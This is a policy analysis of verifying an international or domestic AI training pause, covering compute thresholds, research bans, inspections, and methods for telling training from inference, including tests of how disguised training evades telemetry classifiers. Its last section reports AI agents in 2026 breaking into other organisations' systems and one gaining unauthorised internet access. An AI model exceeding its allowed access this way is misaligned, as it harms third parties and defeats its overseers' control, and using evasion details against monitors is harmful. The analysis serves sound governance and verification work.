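The satellite detection limit of 10,000 chips is too high to enforce the treaty's training limits. A cluster of that size passes the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days and could reach 10^26 in less than ten months. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, passes the treaty's limit in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.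 But a developer who is willing to wait longer needs fewer chips. At 40 percent utilisation, about 80 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the treaty's limit, and the coalition would also need sales records, compulsory declarations, domestic police work and informants.

Article V gives states 120 days to register all their clusters, but an implementation plan in the appendix sets stages: clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This schedule is a little too slow, because a cluster of 9,000 chips found on day 10 could already have completed 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the legal limit.

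### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

All these times hold only if a dangerous model continues to need the same amount of computation. The drafters cite research finding that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. A project that now needs 10,000 chips for a month would need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four, few enough to fit in a couple of shipping containers.

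The coalition could respond by lowering its thresholds each year, but it would soon be trying to register very small clusters. The drafters warn that inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

An average rate also hides sudden jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would have time to adjust its thresholds to a gradual decline, but another discovery on that scale could make them obsolete with little warning. An approach to AI outside today's neural networks might need few specialised chips. For these reasons the drafters conclude that a treaty has to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally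 a bad idea".

### What the research article forbids

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's inspections. It lists methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, and distributed training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. It also lists advances in AI chip manufacturing and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The technical body's research division would classify restricted work as "prohibited" or "controlled". Governments would have to stop prohibited research but could let controlled research continue if they monitored it and opened it to the division for review.

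The restrictions on research don't depend on the size of an experiment. Suppose a graduate student spends three days on eight H100s testing a way to train language models with half the usual computation. The test uses less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins, so Article IV allows it without notice. Article VIII could still forbid it because of its subject, and could also forbid a colleague from working out the method on paper.

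The article would restrict discussion as well as experiments. Governments could not assist or share prohibited research by funding, teaching, publishing, supervising or supplying chips, and they would have to prevent such research by anyone in their jurisdiction. The article leaves unclear whether a professor could still lecture on training methods that were already public. In the United States, a ban on publication would also face First Amendment objections that the Sanders–Casar bill mostly avoids.

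The restriction on algorithmic efficiency research uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically" to exempt minor improvements, presumably to keep the ban narrow. But minor improvements accumulate. Twenty separate methods that each save 5 percent would together cut the cost of training by 64 percent, about as much as a typical year of progress. The research division could control all work on training efficiency, which would restrict a lot of harmless engineering, or it could judge each result alone and miss their combined effect.

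The exemption for applications has a similar weakness, because researchers often cannot know in advance whether their work will advance general abilities. Article VIII encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specialised uses, provided it does not do so. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a system for machine translation, and might reasonably have considered their project exempt under such a rule.

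**Distributed training.** The treaty relies on chips being concentrated in places that inspectors can visit. Methods that let scattered groups of chips train a model together would weaken verification even if they made no model more capable, so the draft restricts them. Ordinary companies also want these methods, for example to combine data centres in different cities. An official would have to judge a method by what it makes possible, regardless of the researcher's purpose.

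The draft bans better chips because they would make hidden clusters harder for inspectors to find. A more efficient chip does the same work with less electricity and heat, so a secret data centre could be smaller and less conspicuous. The ban may be the most expensive part of the article. The drafters count about 900,000 employees at the main companies that design chips, make them or supply the equipment, though only a small share work on relevant research. Chipmakers also use many of the same manufacturing advances in phones and ordinary computers, and the text has no rule for separating these from the advances in "AI-relevant" chips that it restricts.

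**Safety research.** Article VIII has no general exemption for research on making AI safe, even though the halt is meant to allow time for it. Much of this research would be legal because it does not make models more capable. The technical body could also authorise exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, including runs above 10^24 FLOP. Methods that make models both safer and more capable are harder to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, began partly as safety research and then made chatbots far more useful. The research division might delay progress on safety if it banned the next such method, or speed up the development of dangerous AI if it approved it.

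**Agents and prompting.** The treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, and Article VIII's list does not mention them. But the drafters' commentary lists advances in inference algorithms among the research the ban needs to cover. It is therefore unclear whether a company could build a better agent around an old model. Governments would have to settle this before signing, because such work needs no training run that an inspector could notice.

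The treaty leaves most such decisions to the research division. American officials faced a comparable task when they paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments on viruses, but they had a narrower field to classify.

### Checking a ban on research

The draft does not require individual researchers to hold a licence. Its closest equivalents are the review of controlled research, the advance approval of medium-sized training runs and the list of approved techniques. The list is a clever check, because an unfamiliar technique in a monitored run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. But it can only detect an attempt to use a discovery on a declared cluster, so it would miss the discovery itself and any use of it in a hidden run.

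To find restricted research directly, each country would appoint an agency to keep in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The agency would also give scientists a secure way to report forbidden results they discovered by accident, without publishing them. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI developers. Of the eight enforcement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this draft and an earlier MIRI report include monitoring researchers' employment.

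Regular interviews with researchers would be feasible if progress depends on a small group. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, based on the contributor lists of six prominent models and an allowance for companies that publish none. Interviewing each of them twice a year would take 40 interviews every working day, which two large governments could manage. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. If useful ideas can come from that wider population, interviewing only the leading companies' researchers would miss many of them.

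Interviews also depend on candour. The draft allows a researcher's own government to supervise the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials, but an employee of a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it with their government's supervisor present.

Whistleblowers might be more useful for that reason. People who work on a secret project may fear what they are building. Article X would protect them and their families from dismissal, prosecution and violence, void any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report, and require governments to offer them asylum. The draft offers no payment, because a government might see it as a bribe to betray the country. A state already violating the treaty would have little reason to respect its protection of informants, so asylum abroad would probably matter more than legal protection at home.

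If intelligence or an informant pointed to a site, the treaty would allow a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place the host has not declared. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision and could receive at most 20 such visits a year. A host would struggle to remove thousands of chips in a day but could easily delete some code. A more serious problem is that the council must approve each visit by consensus. The United States and China would be its only initial members, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it.

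In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the treaty's drafters, calls verification of the research ban a "question mark" and one of the plan's weak points. He describes the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". He is particularly worried that both powers would divert some chips and a few leading scientists into secret projects before the inspectors arrived. He also warns that the inspectors' task would change if AI systems did most of the research, because they would then have to find out what people were asking their models to do.

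This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. That claim relies partly on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much through inference alone. The paper also warns that verification would become harder, and might become impossible, if models grew much more capable before a treaty took effect.

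A ban that misses some research could still be worth having. Most scientists want to obey the law, keep their jobs and publish their work, so ending open publication and funding would slow the field even if a few secret teams continued. If the ban cut the pace of algorithmic progress to a third, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP would fall below the monitoring threshold after about 12.5 years instead of four. Nobody knows whether a third is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans on the pace of progress to future work, even though how long every compute threshold stays useful depends on it.

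### Military and intelligence programmes

The treaty binds armed forces and intelligence agencies. Each government promises neither to conduct forbidden training nor to permit it, and the text contains no national security exclusion. The registration rule also covers military clusters. Taken literally, the treaty would require any defence ministry, including the Pentagon, to get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before training a medium-sized model in the monitored band, and to give the technical body supervised access to the classified data it used.

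Sensitive sites would have the same obligations as others, but their inspections could involve more automated monitoring, tighter security for visits and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The commentary says that the coalition would still need to confirm that military data centres were not being used for dangerous AI work, but it does not explain how. Automated monitoring is also the least mature part of the plan. The drafters expect secure on-chip systems to take two to five years to develop, so for the first few years the sites that rivals feared most might receive the weakest checks.

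Chip sales records would provide some independent evidence, because even a classified programme has probably bought its chips from a known manufacturer. They would do little to help detect a small military team doing algorithmic research on a few ordinary machines. The drafters accept that spying inside a rival's military facilities may not be feasible, which is partly why they put so much effort into protecting whistleblowers.

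Washington and Beijing could also weaken the rule together. As long as they are the only members of the council, they can amend the treaty without any other state's consent, so they could agree to exempt both their militaries.

### Penalties

The draft leaves penalties for individuals and companies to national law. It requires these penalties to be proportionate and severe enough to deter, but sets no prison terms or fines. Countries could therefore punish the same experiment very differently, and researchers might move to wherever the penalties were lightest.

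If a state violated the treaty, the council could order extra monitoring, require the state to surrender AI hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and limited to preventing superintelligence, and the state taking them must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. A state that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its registered clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

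The drafters say they spell out the consequences because deterrence works better when everyone knows them. That might be true for a small state with one large data centre. But the United States and China, the two countries most able to break the treaty, both have nuclear weapons, and each could veto any formal finding against itself. A strike by either country on the other's data centres could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent. Evidence of a secret research programme would also usually be weaker than evidence of a hidden data centre, and harder to show in public. A government might risk a strike to stop a large training run that it could prove was under way, but it is much less likely to do so over a suspected algorithm.

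## Can an inspector tell inference from training inside a data centre?

The Sanders–Casar bill and the MIRI treaty would both stop new training but let existing models run. An inspector in a declared data centre would need to know whether its chips were doing training or inference, and would learn little by looking at them, because both use the same basic arithmetic on the same machines. But training and inference differ in how much data the chips exchange and in how their power use changes from moment to moment. In 2026, researchers tested checks based on both differences and got good results on conventional training. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it is inference.

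### Why training leaves a trace

To train a large model quickly, developers run many copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips with its own share of the data. Each copy makes predictions (the forward pass), then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass). The result is a gradient, which contains one number for every weight. The copies exchange and average their gradients, update their weights and start again, usually every few seconds.

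A gradient is therefore about as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, one update is about 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link that carries 100 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes. At that rate, communication alone would take more than six years for a run of 100,000 updates.

Copies of a model that serve users have no gradients to share, and each can answer its own users without contacting the others. The data passing in and out is mostly text, which models process as tokens, pieces of words that take about two bytes each. A thousand tokens a second is about 2 kilobytes (KB) a second, so the same link could carry 50,000 times as much.

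Training also uses power differently from inference. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a passage of text takes roughly three times the energy of just processing it. When the chip updates the model's weights, it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and its power draw briefly drops.

### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

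Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a physical barrier based on this difference in traffic. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128. Chips within a group could exchange data at full speed, so they could run a large model together, but the group's connection to anything outside would be very slow. That connection would be fast enough for users' questions and the model's answers but too slow for gradients.

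Scher and Thiergart compare the bandwidth needed for training and inference, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. In conventional training, each group of 128 H100s must send 812 GB per 6.2-second update, or 131 GB a second. A group of the same size serving text needs about 85 KB a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Some newer training methods need much less communication, so Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, to 13 MB a second. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 KB) a second, which is enough to serve text but would still slow training with these methods about a hundredfold.

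Faster inference has since narrowed the gap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that recent chips running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, can process up to 10,000 tokens a second each. A group of 72 would need about 1.4 MB a second for text, 11 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggested. Conventional training of the same model would need about 130 GB a second in each direction, but if the 10,000-fold reduction applied here, training would need only about nine times as much bandwidth as inference. Compressing the text would widen the gap again. A single figure in a statute would still soon be wrong, so a regulator would have to set limits for particular models and chips and revise them often.

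The equipment is simple. The operator would install slower networking hardware, and inspectors would check that no other cables or radio links connected the groups and use cameras to confirm that nobody added any later. Inspectors would learn how much data moved but not what it contained, and they would not need to see any code. The main inconvenience is loading a model. At one megabit a second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load, so the operator would need a supervised fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours.

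Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version under the supervision of Aaron Scher. They connected two servers, each with two A100 chips (the generation before the H100), by an ordinary network cable and measured the traffic between them. Two training jobs, on models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, averaged between 1 and 3 GB a second. Text inference averaged about 10 KB a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB a second, and video generation stayed lower because each clip took so long to compute. A limit of 1 MB a second allowed all the inference jobs to run but would have made the training jobs impractically slow.

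They also tested a training method designed for slow connections, in which the servers synchronised only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the data still moved in bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, and the monitor raised an alert.

These results confirm the basic physics but are limited evidence about a real data centre. The researchers made only a handful of runs, too few to estimate an error rate, and their models were small enough to fit on one or two chips. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and the researchers describe it as "trivially spoofable". They present the image test as reassuring, yet two chips making one image every two seconds came close to the limit. A group of 128 chips would make many more images and need a higher limit, which would also leave more room for training.

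Bandwidth limits also do not prevent training within a group. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 128 H100s could complete 10^23 FLOP in about 23 days, 10^24 in seven and a half months and 10^25 in about six years. The method therefore suits the US bill, with its threshold of 10^25, much better than the treaty, which forbids training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. To enforce the treaty, inspectors would need either smaller groups, which are less efficient for inference, or a second method of monitoring activity within each group.

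### Classifying work from power and other readings

A second approach, workload classification, infers what a chip is doing from indirect measurements. Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic to their host computer. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training.

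The researchers ran 162 different jobs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling 1,404 runs and about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to detect whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, catching 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of everything else. When they trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it scored above 99 percent.

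A false-positive rate of 3 percent is high for continuous monitoring. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, all doing permitted work, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them every 30 seconds. But a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector could ignore isolated alarms and investigate large groups of chips that the classifier flagged repeatedly. This would remove most random errors. It would not help if the classifier consistently misclassified one kind of lawful job as training, or one kind of training as inference.

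In each of five rounds, the two researchers also disguised training in new ways and then improved the classifier. To simulate an inspector facing an unfamiliar disguise, they left one kind of disguise at a time out of the classifier's examples and then tested the classifier on that kind. It detected an average of 92.2 percent of disguised training across all 20 kinds, and at least 99.6 percent when the training used several chips together. In the hardest round, which simulated an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings, detection of unfamiliar disguises ranged from 43 to 87 percent. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught every case.

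The last round suggests that a regulator should keep its classifier secret. A domestic agency could easily do this, but a foreign government would want to examine any monitoring software before allowing it into its data centres. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

More basically, the readings have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can alter them inside the chip, replace them on the way to the inspector or tamper with the monitoring program. Current chips do not guarantee this against an owner who controls all the software. But a company that rents its chips from a cloud provider does not control the host computer and cannot change the readings it reports. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a domestic regulator could apply this method to them fairly soon, provided it trusted the cloud provider. Some cloud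 providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models and would need a different check.

An inspector could instead use their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

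The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise being tested detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth in 48 to 88 percent of cases, and adding a rule that detected the drop in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A company racing its competitors might find that too slow, but a government that wanted a secret model badly enough might accept a run that took three times as long.

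The probe needs physical access to every monitored chip and probably a permanent presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so their results don't show how well the method works on other hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores a different approach, in which inspectors would give a chip their own calculations and measure how it performs, so they would not have to trust the chip or its host.

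Power and network readings reveal little about the operator. They show how busy the chips are, but not the model's weights, the training data or the users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a brief look at the code would make the readings more reliable. An inspector would watch the operator run an approved model, record the pattern of power and network use, and leave. Inspectors would ask to see the code again only if later readings departed from that pattern.

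### Re-running a sample of the outputs

An inspector could put the burden of proof on the operator by asking it to show that its chips were running inference, not training. The operator would log every request and answer, along with the "seed", a number that determines the model's random choices. The inspector would pick log entries at random, and a computer that both sides trusted would run the declared model on those requests and compare its answers with the logged ones.

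The comparison is difficult because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with the load on the server. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same request, sent 1,000 times with the model's random choices turned off. *DiFR* therefore measures how far each token departs from the one the trusted computer would have chosen with the same random seed. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, and the rest usually have only two or three plausible alternatives.

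This leaves an operator little room to substitute another model. From 300 tokens of output, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly stored the model's weights at only 4 bits each to save money. It did poorly at detecting a small change in one model's settings when the provider and the checker used different types of chip. Checking is also typically three to five times as fast as generating, because the checker already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens at once instead of producing them one by one.

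An inspector also needs to know that the log is complete and that nobody has rewritten it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes installing a device on every cable that connects a data centre's chips to the outside world. Each device would compute a hash of the data passing through it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The inspector would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. If the inspector challenged an entry, the operator would have to send the trusted computer data that matched the hash. The operator could check a copy of everything the devices sent out for leaked secrets.

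The number of checks depends only on how small a lie the inspector wants to catch. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1 percent, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of detection, whether the data centre handles a million requests a day or a billion. For p = 0.01 percent, the same chance requires about 32,000 checks.

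Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for the device but have not yet built it. They think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would record only what crosses the data centre's boundary, so it could not detect a training run inside. It should, however, make it very hard to send the finished model out in secret. The operator would have to store its users' conversations for as long as the agreement required, which many users and privacy regulators would dislike.

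The trusted computer is a bigger obstacle. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the checks on a separate, isolated server, so that a company can tightly secure one small system without slowing down its service. The design is meant for a company trying to catch thieves stealing its own model. Between rival governments, the server would hold one side's secrets and produce evidence for the other, so both would have to be sure that nobody, including the firms that made its chips, had tampered with it.

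### Accounting for all the computation

Each of these checks covers some of a data centre's work, and compute accounting combines their results. The inspector estimates how much computation the chips could have done, subtracts what the operator has proved was permitted, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run.

An operator would have to account for almost all of a data centre's computing capacity. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. To show that fewer than 10^25 were unexplained, the operator would have to account for 92 percent of the total. Under the treaty's limit of 10^24, the share rises to more than 99 percent, and to 99.9 percent for a site with 100,000 chips. Few operators keep records that accurate, because their chips sit idle, crash and repeat failed jobs.

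Lawful training also involves repeated calculation, because chips often recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations that actually took 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who saw only the total could not tell whether the extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations were repetition or a second project.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose estimating total computation with power meters and other sensors, then comparing it with declared jobs that a trusted computer has re-run. They think this is possible on existing chips but list several unsolved problems, including how to predict the power that an efficiently run job should use. Bandwidth limits make the accounting easier because a group of chips isolated by a slow link cannot contribute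 to a large run elsewhere, even if its operator keeps poor records.

### Inspectors, cameras and the power switch

The most direct method, which needs no new technology, is for inspectors to read the code running on the chips, confirm that it is the real code, and check whether it updates a model's weights. Inspectors can also ask why a job exists, which no sensor can do. But the code and weights of a frontier model are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a government might guard them as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site for a period, with little contact with home. If the field moved quickly, what they learned might be out of date within months.

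Cameras can't show what a chip is computing, but they support almost every other method by confirming that nobody has removed chips, connected new cables or opened a sealed cabinet. They also reveal the site's layout and staff routines, which is a minor concern for a commercial data centre but a serious one for a military site.

A chip without power cannot train anything. An inspector can confirm that a building is switched off by checking its electricity supply, its backup generators and perhaps a thermal image, without learning anything about the work done there. But switching off the building also stops inference and any ordinary computing there. Powering off makes most sense in an emergency, or for the first weeks of a pause, before inspectors have installed anything better. A government could also switch off only some of the chips, which would leave inspectors less computing to account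 for.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

Most of these tests target conventional training, in which the chips continuously update the model. But a chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning (RL) is running inference, so it performs no backward pass and has no gradients to send.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the main weaknesses of bandwidth limits and leave a full analysis to later work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart raised a similar possibility, that most of the computation in training could shift to generating good training material, which bandwidth limits would not restrict. None of these researchers gives a measured share. Suppose, for illustration, that generation took 80 percent of an RL run of 10^25 operations. An instrument that recognised only weight updates would then register 2 × 10^24 operations. It would also be unclear whether a legal threshold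 for "training" included the computation used to generate attempts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) weakens classification as much as it weakens bandwidth limits. Rahman and Tajdari divide their 867 training runs into five categories, none of which they describe as RL. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete weight update, which is the easiest sign of training to recognise. A five-second recording of an RL run could easily contain none. Both studies' accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well classifiers would detect RL, which leading developers now use heavily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts more broadly that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, as developers gain more from extra computation during use and the two kinds of work come to resemble each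 other.

Supporters of these methods have some answers. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a model cannot learn without weight updates, which always use energy. This is also true of RL, so a monitor that covered every chip might find the smaller group that performed the updates. Scher and Thiergart reply that regulators can revise bandwidth limits as methods change, but concede that some changes could make the limits useless. Baker and colleagues would combine several independent checks, so that a weakness in one would not defeat the whole system.

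Checking which model is running may work better. In an RL run, the updated weights have to reach the chips that generate the next round of attempts. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each update means sending another 200 GB, which would take more than two days over a link of 1 MB a second. To solve the loading problem, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first passing every model through a server the inspector trusts, which would check that the operator is allowed to load it. The same server could block any model whose weights had changed since the pause began.

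Re-running outputs could serve the same purpose inside the data centre. If the chips were using updated weights, their outputs should gradually diverge from those of the registered model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that their method detects compressed weights, but a single RL update might change the outputs less than compression does. Someone would need to test the method on such updates before a government relied on it.

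Under such a system, chips could run only registered models, and any unregistered set of weights would be a violation however the operator had produced it. An inspector would therefore not have to decide whether a given calculation was training or inference. This would fit the Sanders–Casar bill well, because the bill forbids modifying covered models and deploying unreleased ones. However, a company could still use a registered model to do research or to generate training material for use elsewhere. To detect that, an inspector would have to know what people had asked for and where the outputs went, which requires access to the content.

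### What is possible now

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each method in 2024 and estimated how long it would take to develop.

| Method | What it needs | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering chips off | Control of the power supply | High | Under 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits | Slower network equipment, inspections, cameras | High | Under 2 years |
| Power and network patterns, after a brief look at the code | Sensors and temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
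| Classification from chip activity alone | Trustworthy readings | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Usage records and results from other checks | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running a sample of the work | Full logs and a trusted data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | New hardware in tamper-proof enclosures | Medium | 2–5 years |

Some of these estimates look optimistic. Compute accounting is unlikely to be ready within a year if it depends on re-running work, a capability that may take five years to develop. The bandwidth limits were still at the prototype stage in July 2026, about 20 months after the ratings appeared. The reason may be lack of funding more than technical difficulty, since no government had asked for them.

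In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after up to five years of serious effort. Devices attached to cables and servers might take only several months to design, build and install. New security features inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace a large share of those in use. The plan also needs a neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together, where a computer could examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules.

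The two overviews agree on most of the engineering and differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to accept. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for immature technology, so a determined group of states could start soon. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which agreements have to cover secret military and intelligence work, small data centres can train large models together, and algorithms improve quickly. In that case, a government would not let foreign inspectors read its code and would accept only technology that protects its secrets. Baker and colleagues fall between the two. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be available first, and warn that states could probably evade the technical checks until researchers have done much more work on them.

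A domestic pause would avoid many of these difficulties. An American regulator could require cloud companies to hand over their chip readings, send inspectors to read code under confidentiality rules, and punish false records as a crime. It would not need a neutral data centre, because companies already have to trust the government with some of their secrets. With existing tools, it could probably detect a large, conventional training run at a declared commercial site. It would be much less likely to detect an RL run that spent most of its time generating text, unless its inspectors could see which weights the chips were using.

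## What AI companies stopped when they paused themselves in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended part of their own work after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. No law specified what to stop, so the companies had to decide which jobs were too dangerous to continue, and they knew more about those jobs than any legislator could. Neither company reported stopping all training. OpenAI also stopped some inference, which a ban on training alone would permit.

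### OpenAI's pause in July and August

The main pause followed an attack in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first restricted inference. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

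OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Many Astra jobs then had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

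Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Customers' service also continued, but the pause affected inference on OpenAI's research clusters, although the technology site tbreak reported that it covered only training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

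OpenAI kept the smaller runs going partly because, to end the pause and start the largest run, it first needed to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. Developers under a legal pause would need similar evidence. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid any fine-tuning of a covered model, so unless it made an exception, they would have to show that their models were safe without the experiments OpenAI relied on.

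The phrase "intended for deployment" would work badly in a statute. OpenAI knows which models it plans to release, but an inspector would have to take its word for it, and a company could continue a training run by calling it an experiment.

### The September pause and how it ended

The second pause was broader. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

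This pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October must have begun around 20 September. The reference to "internal" inference suggests that customers again kept their access.

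Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. Its frontier models now train without live internet access and use a stored collection of web pages for tasks that involve browsing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that this restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not specify what those safeguards would be.

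OpenAI also kept one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from reaching the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, says the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. In a July post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI said it had paused its own staff's use of a new model after a series of individually acceptable steps led to a result that nobody would have approved. Both decisions were bans on using a single model, and the one reported in July covered internal use, which a ban on public release would miss.

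### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic chose what to stop by the type of task. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools that a model practises with, plus a way of scoring its attempts. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so it stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong and the training that most resembled it. Separately, it had switched off two models in June to comply with a government directive.

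A rule based on environments is more precise than a compute threshold. It could stop a model's training in breaking into computers while letting the model continue to practise mathematics, even if both used the same chips and the same amount of computation. But inspectors could not distinguish the two with a power meter or network monitor. They would have to read the tasks, and someone would have to decide which were "higher-risk", a judgement Anthropic made about its own environments.

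Anthropic had once made a broader commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the summer, none of the company's own rules required it to stop or prevented it from starting again.

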